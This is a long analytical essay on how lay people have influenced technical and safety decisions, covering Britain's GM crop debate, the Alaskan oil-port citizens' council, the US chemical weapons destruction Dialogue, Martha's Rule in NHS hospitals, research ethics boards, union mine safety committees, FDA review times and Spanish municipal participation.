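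Nobody planted the maize. Its maker, Bayer, abandoned the variety on 31 March 2004, three weeks after the announcement, calling it "economically non-viable", according to the Green Liberal Democrats' *Opportunity for rethink on GM crops* (2004). Beckett had expected no planting before spring 2005, so the existing licence would have covered two harvests at most. Opposition MPs had also warned that shoppers would refuse meat from animals raised on GM feed. The participants who wanted a Britain without GM crops therefore got that outcome for the time being, but supermarkets had dropped GM food years before the debate, and Bayer's reasons were commercial. Later that year, the government abolished the commission that had proposed the debate.

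### Panels with a parliament waiting

Denmark had been consulting lay people on gene technology since 1987, on a much smaller scale and more closely tied to a decision. In a Danish consensus conference, a panel of citizens with no stake in the subject questions experts in public and then writes a report with recommendations. The Danish Board of Technology, which parliament had created to assess new technologies, organised these conferences. Levidow's *Democratising Agri-Biotechnology?* describes the first conference, on gene technology in industry and agriculture, which the board timed to coincide with a parliamentary debate. The panel recommended excluding animals from the national gene technology research programme for 1987–1990, and parliament voted to exclude them.

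The decision clearly matched the lay recommendation, though parliament may have been heading there anyway. A "green" majority had already banned the release of GM organisms in 1986 unless scientists knew enough about the ecological consequences. Levidow thinks the conference had a deeper effect by contributing to a wider debate. Over the next three years, the board and an adult education association supported more than 500 local meetings, and environmental groups gave members of parliament questions for regulators. Under that pressure, Danish officials asked how a GM crop would change farmers' use of weedkiller, a question most other EU governments were ignoring. The conference's influence on this cannot be separated from that of the campaigners.

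In 1994, London's Science Museum copied the Danish format, but without parliament's involvement, for a consensus conference on plant biotechnology. A public research council paid for it after being persuaded that crops were the least contentious part of the field. Parliament had no decision to make on the subject, but the panel's report was useful to environment officials who were trying to protect their safety rules from industry and other ministries. A survey of such exercises across Europe found that they seldom had a demonstrable effect on political decisions. The Danish conference of 1987 appears to be one of the exceptions.

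A later British consultation, on mitochondrial donation, concerned a decision that ministers had yet to make. Mitochondria, the structures that supply a cell with energy, carry a little DNA of their own, and faults in it can cause fatal disease in children. Doctors can avoid passing on the faults by combining the parents' main DNA with a donor's healthy mitochondria. British law did not allow this in treatment, but ministers could propose regulations to permit it. In 2012 the fertility regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, consulted the public on their behalf. It held workshops with recruited citizens, commissioned a representative survey, ran open meetings and published a questionnaire that anyone could answer.

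Self-selection again affected the open questionnaire, where more respondents opposed the treatment than supported it, while the recruited citizens and the survey sample were broadly favourable. Because the regulator had used several methods, it could tell ministers in 2013 that support was general, although critics accused it of playing down the questionnaire. Parliament changed the law in 2015. Scientists and affected families had also pressed for the change, and expert panels had reviewed the safety evidence, so nobody can say how many votes the consultation changed. But it gave members of parliament a better measure of public opinion than GM Nation? had given Beckett.

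### Who frames the question

Levidow objects that official exercises on GM crops narrow the question, much as the fertility regulator did by asking about one treatment for one group of diseases. He argues that governments had already decided that agricultural biotechnology was progress and let citizens discuss only how to manage it, which he calls "biotechnologising democracy". When citizens asked who would control the food supply, or whether farming needed the technology at all, officials turned their questions into proposals for labels and safety checks.

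His best evidence comes from an exercise in Germany in 1991–1992, which brought together about fifty representatives of industry, regulators, environmental groups and others to assess crops that tolerate weedkiller. The environmental groups wanted to compare these crops with other ways of controlling weeds, but the organisers refused. The rules required critics to prove a risk to justify a ban, while supporters lost nothing if they failed to prove a benefit. The environmental groups walked out before the end, partly because of the volume of expert reports they had to read. Wolfgang van den Daele, who coordinated the exercise, answered that people who present their case as scientific must accept scientific judgement on the facts. That is fair about the facts, but the choice of what to compare was not a scientific finding.

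The British trials had a similar weakness. Most of the conventional maize in them was treated with atrazine, a weedkiller so harsh that the EU was phasing it out, and a committee of MPs argued that almost anything would look good by comparison. A reanalysis in *Nature* found that the result still held. But Beckett told the Commons that the best and worst crops for wildlife in the trials were both conventional. The government had spent years comparing GM with non-GM farming, when the choice of crop and the way farmers managed it could matter more, and it had far less power over those.

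Officials can reasonably reply that they cannot act on a debate about everything. *Experiences in Engaging the Public on Biotechnology Advances and Regulation* contrasts GM Nation?, whose effect on policy nobody had defined in advance, with a consultation by the European Food Safety Authority. The authority asked what information companies should supply when they apply to release a GM animal. It could use answers to that question, but not opinions on whether Europe should have GM animals. Pidgeon, one of the evaluators of GM Nation?, observed that scientists, economists and members of the public were judging GM crops by different criteria, and that ministers had no agreed way to choose when the results conflicted.

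The Danish panel of 1987 raised ethical as well as safety concerns, and parliament could act on the panel's advice because it was about to vote on a research budget. In 2003, British participants told a minister that they distrusted companies, but the minister was deciding on a licence under rules that recognised only harm. Someone who controlled research money, or decided who pays when crops contaminate a neighbour's field, could have used what they said. Even a precise proposal may not be adopted. In 1998, a French citizens' panel on GM crops asked for a citizens' commission inside the government's scientific advisory committee, but the parliamentary office that had organised the panel recommended keeping the commission separate from the committee.

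### Gene-edited crops

Britain has since left the EU and can write its own rules. Gene editing alters a plant's DNA at a chosen point, often without adding genes from another species. The Genetic Technology (Precision Breeding) Act of 2023 exempts a gene-edited plant from the GM rules if traditional breeding could have produced the same change. The detailed rules for plants took effect in November 2025 and allow companies to bring such crops to market in 2026. They apply only in England and do not require a label on the food.

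Lay views do not appear to have shaped the central choice. Most individuals who replied to the government's 2021 consultation wanted gene-edited organisms to stay under the GM rules, but ministers relaxed the rules anyway. The respondents had selected themselves, as had the people who filled in forms in 2003, so their answers are weak evidence of public opinion. Ministers made this choice without the constraint of European law, which Beckett could cite in 2004 as a reason why public opposition could not settle the matter.

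## Permanent lay powers at an oil port, weapons plants and hospitals

Some lay people have won powers that outlast a single decision, unlike the participants in GM Nation?, who had no further part in British crop policy once its six weeks were over. In Alaska, residents run a council that monitors an oil terminal with the operator's money. Residents near two US weapons depots helped choose the technology for destroying nerve and mustard agents. In England, relatives who think a hospital patient is getting worse can call in a clinician from outside the patient's treatment team.

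### A watchdog that the oil company pays for

On 24 March 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* hit a reef in Prince William Sound, Alaska, and spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil. Congress identified complacency in the industry and among regulators as a root cause, according to *About the Council*, by the Prince William Sound Regional Citizens' Advisory Council (PWSRCAC). The council's board represents the towns, fishing fleets, Native communities and other groups that the spill harmed. The council grew out of a committee that began work within months of the accident. Ginsburg, Sterling and Gotteherer, who worked with the council in its early years, called it "a national experiment" in giving citizens a voice in corporate decisions.

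The council's powers come from a contract and a law. In February 1990 its founders signed a contract with Alyeska, the company that runs the trans-Alaska pipeline and the tanker terminal at Valdez. Alyeska promised to leave the council independent and to fund it every year for as long as oil flows through the pipeline. Six months later Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act, which required citizens' councils in Prince William Sound and Cook Inlet, another Alaskan oil port. Alaska's Senator Frank Murkowski proposed the amendment containing that requirement. The contract and the Act resemble each other because many of the same people worked on both, as PWSRCAC's *Oil Pollution Act 1990* explains.

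The Act makes it hard for Alyeska to stop paying. The contract replaces the Act's own scheme only while Alyeska funds the council and the federal government certifies each year that the council represents the area. If the money stopped, the Act's scheme would apply, and the oil companies would have to fund a council to keep their spill plans approved. They cannot legally ship oil without approved plans. The Act set the payment at up to $2 million a year, adjusted for inflation. Alyeska and the council can agree on more, which gives the company some bargaining power over any increase, but it has very little power over whether the council survives.

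The council spends much of the money on technical work. It has offices in Anchorage and Valdez, employs its own staff and hires outside specialists. Reviewing spill plans is one of its main tasks. It has also run its own pollution monitoring since 1993, testing mussels and seabed sediment for hydrocarbons, so it does not have to rely on Alyeska to learn whether oil is getting into the water. The monitoring budget was $150,460 in the 2025 financial year, according to PWSRCAC.

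The council (PWSRCAC) can only advise. PolicyRisk's *Terminal and tanker oversight and monitoring* summarises the Act as barring the councils from suing anyone except to enforce a contract. But the contract with Alyeska sets up a formal process for showing that the company has seriously considered the council's advice. In its first months, the council commented on a draft of Alyeska's spill plan. The council itself reported that the company incorporated these comments into major revisions, but Alyeska had strong reasons to rewrite the plan anyway.

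### How much of the tanker escort system the council caused

A tug had accompanied the *Exxon Valdez* through the narrows near the port but turned back before the tanker reached the reef. In July 1989 Alyeska began escorting loaded tankers all the way through the Sound, and the 1990 Act required two escort vessels for every loaded single-hulled tanker. The council deserves little credit for this first step, because it did not yet have its contract when the escorts started, and the state and Congress needed little persuading after such a spill.

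The council had more to do with the second step. Escorts are of little use if they cannot hold a drifting tanker in a storm, and in the early 1990s the council pressed to find out whether the existing ones could. It studied the problem with the shipping companies, Alyeska, the Coast Guard and the state, and together they oversaw a risk assessment, completed in 1996. The assessment estimated that the measures taken since the spill had already removed most of the risk, and found that a more powerful tug at Hinchinbrook Entrance, where the Sound meets the open ocean, would reduce it further. The companies stationed one there, and by 2000 purpose-built tugs had joined the fleet. Because the council helped oversee the study, it could question the assumptions before the results came out, which lay members who join a committee late usually cannot do. The companies and regulators also oversaw the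 study, so the council deserves only part of the credit.

The third step is the best test of the council's influence. The 1990 Act phased out single-hulled tankers by 2015, and the two-escort rule would have lapsed with them. The council campaigned to keep the rule, and in 2010 Congress extended it to double-hulled tankers in Prince William Sound. The 1990 rule had also covered Puget Sound in Washington State, which had no council of this kind, and Congress did not extend it there. This suggests that the council made a difference, although Alaskans also remembered a disaster and had determined senators. Cook Inlet weakens the case a little, because it has had a council under the same Act since 1990 but the federal escort rule has never applied there.

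No tanker has had a major spill in Prince William Sound since 1989. This is weak evidence of the council's effect, because such accidents are rare and because double hulls and closer tracking of ships arrived in the same period. The escort fleet also brought hazards. In December 2009 one of its tugs, while checking for ice, ran onto the reef that the *Exxon Valdez* had hit. The shipping companies pay for the escorts, which cost far more than the council does.

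### Choosing how to destroy chemical weapons

In the 1980s Congress ordered the Army to destroy its chemical weapons, and the Army decided to burn them at the depots where it stored them. Residents near several depots feared the emissions. Senator Wendell Ford of Kentucky asked Congress's technical advisers, the Office of Technology Assessment, to examine alternatives to burning, and they reported in 1992. Two years later Kentucky passed a law creating a citizens' commission for the Blue Grass depot. The governor appoints its nine members, seven of them local citizens.

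The residents won their main legal victory in 1996, when Congress told the Defense Department to demonstrate at least two alternatives to incineration for "assembled" weapons, meaning rockets and shells that still contain explosives. Congress also froze the money for building incinerators at Blue Grass and at Pueblo, Colorado, until 180 days after the department reported the results. The National Academies credit local opponents, who worked through Kentucky's members of Congress, with a key role in creating the programme to demonstrate alternatives. The Army built incinerators in Alabama, Arkansas, Oregon and Utah despite residents' opposition.

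The freeze changed how the Army dealt with its critics. Until then, the Army had made decisions, announced them and asked for comments because the law required it, according to CPEO (1997), a mailing list about military pollution. The Army then agreed with the Chemical Weapons Working Group, a coalition against incineration, that citizens should take part before anyone had chosen a technology. They set up the Dialogue, a group of regulators, Army staff and citizens from nine states.

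The Dialogue had unusual control over the question. The National Academies' *Interim Design Assessment for the Pueblo Chemical Agent Destruction Pilot Plant* (2005) reports that the Dialogue wrote the request for proposals, reviewed the bids and specified three sets of criteria for judging them. Unlike the critics in the German exercise on GM crops, these citizens helped to write the terms for comparing the technologies. Between meetings, four members followed the technical evaluation with an independent consultant, whom the programme paid to advise them. The Defense Department kept the final decision, so the arrangement counts as partnership rather than citizen control on Arnstein's ladder.

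The department chose neutralisation for Pueblo in 2002 and for Blue Grass in 2003. Workers or machines take a weapon apart, drain the agent and mix it with hot water or a caustic solution, which breaks it down into a much less toxic liquid called hydrolysate. The liquid still needs treatment. Pueblo, which held about 2,600 tons of mustard agent, used microbes to digest the hydrolysate. Blue Grass, which held 523 tons of nerve and mustard agents, planned to destroy its hydrolysate with water at very high temperature and pressure. Pueblo finished on 22 June 2023 and Blue Grass on 7 July, which completed the destruction of the declared US stockpile.

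Neither plant kept entirely to the original plan. DVIDS, the US military's news service, notes that the programme later added machines that destroy munitions by detonating them in sealed chambers. At Blue Grass, engineers abandoned the high-pressure process, and the programme sent the hydrolysate to a commercial incinerator in Port Arthur, Texas. The National Academies' *Review Criteria for Successful Treatment of Hydrolysate* (2015), which considered what to do if on-site treatment failed, had already listed the effects of off-site shipments among the community's concerns. Hydrolysate is far less dangerous than nerve agent, but Port Arthur residents had no seat on Kentucky's commission.

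### What the delay cost

The two plants together cost more than $10 billion and finished over eleven years after the last of the Army's incinerators, which closed in January 2012. During those years, people near the depots lived with the risk that ageing weapons would leak, catch fire or explode. The National Academies reported the Army's estimates of the chance that such an accident would kill at least one member of the public.

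| Depot | If the weapons stayed in storage for 20 more years | While an incinerator burned them |
|---|---|---|
| Blue Grass, Kentucky | 1 in 64 | 1 in 83,000 |
| Umatilla, Oregon | 1 in 400 | 1 in 300,000 |
| Pine Bluff, Arkansas | 1 in 33 | 1 in 20,000 |

If the storage risk at Blue Grass was constant, it was about 1 in 1,280 a year, so less than six days of storage were as likely to kill a neighbour as the whole incineration campaign would have been. Assuming an incinerator there would have finished in January 2012, when the last of the others did, choosing neutralisation added about eleven and a half years of storage and a risk of roughly 1 in 110. The true figure is somewhat lower, because the stockpile shrank once destruction began in 2019. No such accident happened, but a risk of nearly 1% is a lot to accept to avoid one of 1 in 83,000.

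The sum leaves out some points in the residents' favour. The Army's figures covered deaths from accidents, whereas many residents worried about breathing small amounts of pollution for years. Neutralisation also caused only part of the delay, because the Pentagon held back money for both plants in the mid-2000s. The Army had neutralised its stocks in Maryland and Indiana by 2008, sooner than most incinerators finished, though those stocks were in bulk containers without explosives. Lawsuits might also have delayed an incinerator in Kentucky for years.

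The delay at Pueblo is easier to defend because the Army's assessment put the risk there far lower than at the other sites, for storage as well as incineration, so waiting exposed the neighbours to little extra danger. At Blue Grass, the delay probably put residents at more risk of sudden death than the incinerator would have. Residents there did make real gains in areas other than safety. They got a process they could accept, and the National Academies' 2015 review describes how "critical trust" grew between the community and the Army after a severe breakdown.

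### How Martha's Rule works

Martha Mills was 13 when she injured her pancreas in a fall from her bicycle. In hospital she developed sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and she died in 2021. Her family had told staff she was getting worse, but staff did not act. In 2022 a coroner found that she would probably have survived if doctors had moved her to intensive care earlier. Her parents, Merope Mills and Paul Laity, campaigned for a right to a second opinion, and the National Health Service (NHS) in England began introducing Martha's Rule at 143 pilot sites in May 2024.

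Staff must ask patients at least once a day how they feel and whether they are getting better or worse. A worried patient or relative should first tell the team on the ward. If they think the team is not responding, they can ring a dedicated number that the hospital advertises on posters. A clinician who is not directly responsible for the patient's care then assesses the patient or brings in someone with the right skills, and tells the caller the result. Hospital staff can use the same route when they think colleagues are missing something.

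The caller can oblige the hospital to look again but cannot demand a particular treatment. This power rests on a contract. NHS England's *Martha's Rule*, a set of core standards, quotes a clause in the 2026/27 NHS Standard Contract that requires hospital trusts to have all parts of the scheme in place by 31 March 2027. The government extended the scheme to maternity services in June 2026, and in September the NHS announced that accident and emergency departments would follow by March 2028.

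### What the call figures show

People made more than 19,000 calls between September 2024 and July 2026, including a record 1,678 in July, according to Healthcare Today's *Martha’s Rule to be rolled out to all A&Es* (2026). NHS England's *Martha’s Rule Programme March 2026* breaks down the first 13,481 calls by what happened next.

| Result of the call, September 2024 to March 2026 | Calls |
|---|---|
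| Patient deteriorating: transfer or referral to more specialised care | 574 |
| Patient deteriorating: other change in treatment | 1,930 |
| Patient deteriorating: advice, no change in treatment | 1,832 |
| Another clinical concern, such as a delayed test or medicine | 3,340 |
| Poor communication or discharge planning | 3,360 |
| Anything else | 2,445 |

About one call in five led to a change in treatment for a deteriorating patient. Relatives made 72% of all calls. Reviewers judged that the patient was deteriorating in 29% of relatives' calls and 20% of patients' own, compared with 60% of calls from staff. Staff were better at spotting deterioration, but relatives and patients called so much more often that they still made nearly three-quarters of the calls for patients who were deteriorating.

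NHS England's *1,000 NHS staff call Martha's Rule helplines in first 18 months* (2026) describes the first 524 transfers as "potentially life-saving". That description is generous, because of the 574 transfers by the end of March, 200 were to intensive care or high-dependency units, while 203 were referrals to a specialist or moves to a specialist ward, and hospitals recorded 78 as "other". The changes in treatment also include 57 patients whom doctors placed on an end-of-life pathway, which may have been right and kind but did not save their lives.

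NHS England's comparison with early warning scores makes the figures more persuasive, because it shows that relatives, patients and staff were noticing problems that the scores missed. Nurses calculate these scores from measurements such as heart rate and temperature, and a high enough score automatically triggers a review. Between June 2025 and March 2026, staff had recorded a score before 2,255 of the calls about deterioration. In 1,816 of these cases the score was too low to trigger a review, but 1,248 of those calls led to a transfer or another change in treatment.

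Without the call, a doctor on the next round might have ordered the same scan a few hours later. That delay matters a great deal in sepsis but hardly at all in many other conditions. NHS England does not say how many lives the calls saved. It counts calls, not patients, so one person may appear several times, and it has no record of people who were getting worse but never rang. It warns against using the data to compare ways of detecting deterioration.

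Some hospitals already had a similar service. Patient Safety Learning's *Martha's Rule* (2026), a blog post by an anonymous outreach nurse, describes one that had run for six years as Call for Concern. It usually received five to ten calls a month, mostly from people with real worries about a patient's condition. The nurse writes that publicity for Martha's Rule has since brought more calls about complaints and waiting times. This is one nurse's experience, but it fits the national figures, which show that two-thirds of calls do not concern a deteriorating patient. These calls may still be useful, and a delayed medicine is a safety problem too, but they take up the time of clinicians who also look after the sickest patients.

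It is still unclear how much staff time the scheme requires. Seven trusts tried it in their emergency departments from September 2025 to March 2026 and received only 69 calls. They managed without extra clinical staff, though a busier helpline might need them.

It is also unclear who benefits most. In a survey of 2,047 people in September 2025, 32% had heard of Martha's Rule, and people with a higher education were four times more likely to know of it. But the poorest fifth of areas accounted for 25.8% of the calls about deterioration and 21.3% of hospital care, while the richest fifth accounted for 14.5% and 18.2%. Poorer patients may be using the scheme more readily, or they may be sicker when they reach hospital. The survey and interviews come from *Martha's Rule in Action* (2026), an independent evaluation by the NIHR Policy Research Unit in Quality, Safety and Outcomes that studied three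 hospital trusts closely. It found that patients, families and staff felt the scheme amplified their voices, and its findings helped to shape the core standards.

A larger evaluation began in July 2026 and will take three years. The NIHR Patient Safety Research Collaborations' *National Martha's Rule Summative Evaluation* lists unanswered questions, including whether the scheme reduces deterioration. The NHS is introducing the scheme in every acute hospital, so researchers will soon have none without it for comparison. The staggered start may help, since they can compare hospitals that began in 2024 with those that began a year later. But the first group volunteered, and hospitals that volunteer for a safety scheme may already be safer.

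### Who can cut the money, withhold data or ignore the advice

| | Alaskan council | Weapons Dialogue | Martha's Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Alyeska, under a contract backed by federal law | The Defense Department, from money Congress votes | Hospitals, from NHS budgets |
| Where lay people get information | Alyeska, regulators and the council's own monitoring | The Army programme, with help from a consultant | What they see at the bedside and what staff tell them |
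| Who can reject their view | Alyeska and the regulators | The Defense Department | The reviewing clinician |

The Alaskan council shows that a company can pay for its own watchdog without controlling it, provided that stopping the payments would hurt the company more than the criticism does. Alyeska's promise of independence is more credible than most such promises because its shipping depends on keeping it. The government also has some power over the council, since the Coast Guard certifies it, but to withhold certification it would have to argue that the council no longer represented the area.

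The Dialogue's position was less secure. Congress could have released the money for incinerators at any time, and in the 2000s the Pentagon slowed the alternatives by underfunding them. The citizens had influence because the Pentagon could not burn the weapons stored in two states until it had tested another method, and because powerful members of Congress kept that restriction in place.

The right to call under Martha's Rule is the easiest of these powers to use because it is free and doesn't require persuading a committee. Its legal basis is weaker than the Alaskan council's, because it depends on a standard contract that the NHS revises regularly and could rewrite without an Act of Parliament. The reviewer also usually works for the same hospital as the doctors whose decisions are being questioned. Martha's parents believed that hierarchy and some doctors' resistance to challenge contributed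 to her death, and both may also influence a colleague from another ward. NHS England publishes national totals, but a family has no consultant of its own to read the patient's notes.

None of these arrangements lets lay people stop dangerous work themselves, as union safety representatives in some mines can. The Alaskan council comes closest to being able to check what experts tell it, because it can test the mussels itself and publish the results, whether or not Alyeska takes its advice.

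## Observational studies across many committees, mines and decisions

A study of one hospital helpline or oil-port council can show what lay people achieved there, but not whether such arrangements usually work. Researchers have therefore compared many ethics committees, coal mines, drug reviews and local councils. Comparing many cases also lets them count rare events. A single mine may go decades without a death, but about 2,600 American coal mines had 353 deaths in total over eighteen years.

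Places with lay involvement may differ from the rest in other ways, and studying more cases does not solve this problem. If the places do differ, a study of ten thousand cases will give a more precise estimate than a study of a hundred, but both estimates will be wrong in the same direction.

### What community members do on research ethics boards

In the United States, an institutional review board at a hospital or university must approve most research on people before it begins. Federal rules require each board to have at least one member with no other tie to the institution, usually called a community member. For *The participation of community members on medical institutional review boards* (2012), Lidz, Simon and colleagues observed and recorded 17 meetings that community members attended at large medical research centres. They also interviewed 15 community members and 152 other members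 and staff.

Boards commonly assign each application to a few reviewers, and the primary reviewer leads the discussion. Community members seldom served as primary reviewers and were hesitant about the role. As second or third reviewers, they were less active than other members in the same position. They contributed much more to discussions of applications the board had not assigned to them.

Lay members who were reviewers were also more likely than others to bring up confidentiality. When they weren't reviewers, they talked more about consent, meaning what researchers would tell volunteers before asking them to take part. Someone without scientific training can be useful on both subjects. For example, a person who doesn't know what "randomised" means is well placed to notice that a consent form never explains it.

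Lidz and colleagues concluded that community members offered a non-scientist's view of the research more than they represented any community. Unlike these members, the activists on the federal AIDS committees answered to an organised group.

*The Silent Majority* (Candilis, Lidz and colleagues, 2012), a companion study of meetings at eight leading medical centres, found that chairs and primary reviewers did most of the talking about applications and that other members, not just those from the community, added little. So a lay member's silence may have less to do with being lay than with rarely being the primary reviewer.

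These recordings are better evidence than members' memories of what they said, but how much members speak is only loosely related to how much influence they have. One question about a consent form could change what thousands of volunteers are told. To measure influence, researchers would have to compare the applications and consent forms from before and after each meeting.

It is also unclear what boards want from their lay members. *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research on Research Ethics Board Membership* reports that many countries require such members without making clear what they should contribute, and that boards recruit them unsystematically. Some have close links to the university whose research they review, and some are retired doctors or scientists, who would bring little of the outsider's view that the rules are meant to secure. The review also cites a study in which healthy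 people rated typical research risks higher than federal regulations would. A board might want to hear about this difference in judgement, but it is less likely to hear it from retired doctors.

Rothstein (2003) found similar uncertainty about representation at the UK's Food Standards Agency, which in 2002 consulted interested parties on how to manage the possible risk that sheep carried BSE, or mad cow disease. He reports in *Precautionary bans or sacrificial lambs?* that the process brought fewer benefits because participants could interpret both "consumer interests" and "precaution" in more than one way, it was not fully open, and it left out key stakeholders.

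Speaking for consumers is an ambiguous role. One representative could call for a ban on some sheep products to protect people's health, and another could oppose it to keep food cheap and leave the choice to shoppers. Rothstein studied a single process, so he cannot show how common such problems are. But his study points to a limit of recording meetings, since the tapes contain nothing from people the organisers did not invite.

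### Miners who can inspect and stop work

Coal mines, unlike ethics boards, have records of who was hurt and killed. At mines organised by the United Mine Workers of America, the main American miners' union, miners serve on a health and safety committee. The members need no professional credential, but they know the mine from working in it. They can inspect it themselves and accompany federal inspectors. They attend meetings before and after inspections, keep track of appeals, and train other miners. In extreme cases, the union's contract with the coal operators lets them shut down a hazardous section.

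The right to accompany an inspector lets miners use what they know about the mine. An inspector sees it only on certain days, while someone who works there may know which conveyor jams every week or where the roof has started to drip. The power to stop work is binding in a way that few other lay powers have been, because the company has to act even while people still disagree about how dangerous the section is. The union also employs regional safety representatives and a national staff in Washington to support committee members.

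Morantz (2013), in *Coal Mine Safety*, compared union and non-union mines from 1993 to 2010. She limited the comparison to underground mines producing bituminous coal, the most common kind, because surface mines have different risks and few are unionised. Her main analysis covered 2,635 mines, of which 355 had a union for at least part of the period.

Morantz's first problem was that a union may change how many injuries miners report as well as how many they suffer. Non-union miners may not report a bad back because they fear losing their jobs, while some unions may encourage weak or exaggerated claims. She therefore used four measures that differ in how easily an injury can go unreported. With a doctor's help, she defined a group of "traumatic" injuries, such as fractures, amputations and burns, which are visible and hard to dispute.

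| Measure | Estimated difference at union mines | How easily cases go unreported |
|---|---|---|
| Non-traumatic injuries, including repetitive strain | 35% more | Very easily |
| All injuries | 15% more | Easily |
| Traumatic injuries | 24% fewer | With difficulty |
| Deaths | 65% fewer | Hardly ever |

Union mines look safer when judged by injuries that are harder to hide. This pattern would be expected if they were safer and also reported more of their minor injuries. Someone who looked only at total injuries would have concluded that unions made mines more dangerous. Anyone who judges a safety body by the number of recorded incidents risks the same mistake, because a body that encourages people to speak up will tend to raise that number.

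Morantz's summary gives the reductions as 14–32% for traumatic injuries and 29–83% for deaths. These ranges reflect statistical uncertainty about the average difference, not variation between mines. The range for deaths is wide because only 75 of the 353 deaths happened at union mines.

### Whether the union made the difference

The average union mine had 193 full-time workers and had been open for 17 years, compared with 58 workers and 7 years for the average non-union mine. Nearly a third of the union mines used longwall mining, in which a machine shears coal from a long face, but only 4% of the non-union mines did.

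Morantz adjusted for these differences and for productivity, the size of the controlling company, the federal inspection district, and each mine's injuries and penalty points over the previous year. This last adjustment could hide part of a union's benefit, since a good safety committee would have reduced the previous year's injuries too. In a second version, covering 1998 to 2010, she added confidential government data, such as the thickness of the coal seams. The estimated reduction in traumatic injuries rose to 31%. The estimated reduction in deaths was 58%, though that figure is less certain because there were fewer years of data.

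Morantz could not measure how inherently dangerous each mine was. Most researchers who have considered the point think that hazardous mines are more likely to unionise. If so, her figures understate the safety benefit of unions. But they could overstate it, because operators who spend least on safety might also be the best at defeating unions, which would leave the worst mines in the non-union group. Morantz knew of no research confirming this possibility but thought it plausible.

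Differences between union and non-union miners could also explain the result. In a national survey from 2010, the median union miner was 51 and the median non-union miner 45 or 46. According to one review that Morantz cites, young workers have more non-fatal injuries and older workers more fatal ones. Age might therefore explain why union mines had fewer non-fatal injuries, but it probably does not explain why they also had fewer deaths. Union miners may also have been more experienced and better paid, but Morantz had no data to check either.

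Following the same mine before and after it gains or loses a union avoids many of these problems, because its geology stays the same. Morantz did this for the 164 mines in her data that changed status, and reported the results in an appendix. Deaths were again much lower with a union, by about 62%. But traumatic injuries were only 10% lower, a difference that chance could easily produce, and the version with confidential data showed no reduction.

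Morantz gives these results little weight because the mines were so unusual. More than half had been through an upheaval at around the same time, such as a change of owner or the loss of over half their production, which could affect safety on its own. Her objection is reasonable, but it means the finding on injuries depends on comparing different mines, which may have differed in ways she did not measure.

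### Whether the committees were the reason

A union brings a safety committee, but it also negotiates pay and gives miners some protection when they complain, so the study cannot isolate the committees' effect. Some patterns in the data still fit an explanation based on committees.

The benefit was concentrated in big mines. In the largest quarter of mines, those with a union had 30% fewer traumatic injuries, and in the next quarter 18% fewer. There was no clear reduction in the smaller half. Morantz had expected the opposite, because large firms already have strong reasons to invest in safety, so a union should have less to add. She suggests that a union in a small mine may struggle to run an active committee, do its own inspections and send someone with every federal inspector. The average union mine in the smallest quarter had only 16 full-time workers.

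The benefit also seems to have taken a long time to appear. In 1993–1998, traumatic injuries were only 8% lower at union mines than at non-union mines, a difference that could have been chance. In the next two six-year periods, they were about a third lower. Studies of the 1970s had generally found either no difference or more injuries at union mines. Morantz applied a method similar to that of one such study to her own data and got results broadly similar to her main ones, which suggests that the mines had changed and that the older statistical methods do not entirely explain the different findings.

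The union's committees already had their rights to inspect and stop work in the 1980s, so the rights alone do not explain an improvement in the late 1990s. Morantz thinks the most promising explanation is the systematic training of committee members, which the union began to pay for after a change of leadership in 1982. "It can take a generation to institutionalize a robust safety culture," one official told her. She acknowledges that she had little direct evidence for this explanation. Calmer labour relations could also have helped, after a decade of frequent strikes.

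Tougher federal inspection could also explain the difference in injuries between union and nonunion mines. Inspectors spend more hours at union mines and propose higher fines there for serious violations, though the miners who accompany them may account for some of this. But Morantz found that the enforcement gap was greatest at small mines, where unions made no clear difference to injuries, so tougher inspection is probably not the main reason.

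This is fairly good evidence that unions reduced serious harm in large mines from the late 1990s, and weaker evidence that the lay committees were responsible. It is still much stronger evidence about safety outcomes than anything from Cambridge or Prince William Sound, where the accidents people feared were too rare to compare.

### Patient organisations and the speed of drug approval

The campaigns over AIDS and ALS drugs raise the question of whether the FDA generally moves faster when patients are well organised. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter tested this statistically in *Groups, the Media, Agency Waiting Costs, and FDA Drug Approval* (2002) by comparing the agency's review times for different drugs. He found that reviews were shorter when the disease's richest patient organisation was wealthier and when the disease received more media coverage. The number of patient organisations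 also mattered, but not proportionally, so a tenth group did not necessarily have as much effect as the first.

Changes in the party or ideology of the president, congressional majorities and the committees that oversee the FDA made no apparent difference to drug approval. Carpenter concluded that political influence on approval works mainly through signals from patient groups and the media about which diseases people care about.

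He explained the motive in an interview for Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008). When the FDA misses a deadline for reviewing a drug, it mainly suffers damage to its reputation. Investors, financial analysts and patient groups start to weigh in as the date approaches. On this account, patients can have an effect without a seat on any committee, because officials will try to avoid their criticism.

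Carpenter adjusted for many clinical factors, but drugs for diseases with wealthy patient organisations could get fast reviews for other reasons. Such an organisation might have paid for earlier research on the disease, giving the FDA's reviewers clearer evidence. Newspapers might also write more about a disease when a promising drug for it is on the way. In either case, the FDA would have reviewed the drug quickly without any pressure from patients.

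A faster review is not necessarily safer or better, as ALS patients found with Relyvrio. Carpenter wanted legislators to consider the quality of the FDA's reviews as well as their speed, and to fund more staff for the agency. His findings also suggest that the system is unfair, because people with an equally serious disease but no rich organisation behind them may wait longer.

### What Spanish councils did with residents' proposals

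Local government differs greatly from drug regulation, but it produces enough citizen proposals to show which ones officials accept. In *Cherry-picking participation* (2017), Font, Smith and colleagues traced what happened to proposals that residents of three Spanish regions made to their councils between 2007 and 2011. To avoid choosing famous successes, they drew a varied sample by lot from lists of several hundred exercises, ending up with 39 exercises in 25 municipalities. They then took up to twenty proposals from each exercise.

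In 2014, researchers checked documents and carried out 162 interviews to establish what had become of 611 proposals. They looked for evidence that councils had acted, and did not count promises. They dropped cases in which key informants contradicted each other. Councils had carried out 36% of the remaining proposals in full and 32% in part or in altered form, and had rejected or abandoned the other 32%. They had fully carried out every proposal in four of the 39 exercises, none in three, and some but not all in the other 32.

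Font and colleagues then estimated how various features changed a proposal's chance of full adoption, holding the others constant.

| Comparison | Chance of full adoption |
|---|---|
| Strong support from both governing politicians and civil servants, or from one or neither | 46% or 17% |
| Low or high cost | 49% or 24% |
| Outside funding, or none | 49% or 31% |
| In line with existing practice, or a challenge to it | 42% or 26% |
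| From participatory budgeting, or from another kind of exercise | 51% or 30% |
| From an exercise with facilitators, outside consultants and good information, or with none of these | 45% or 24% |

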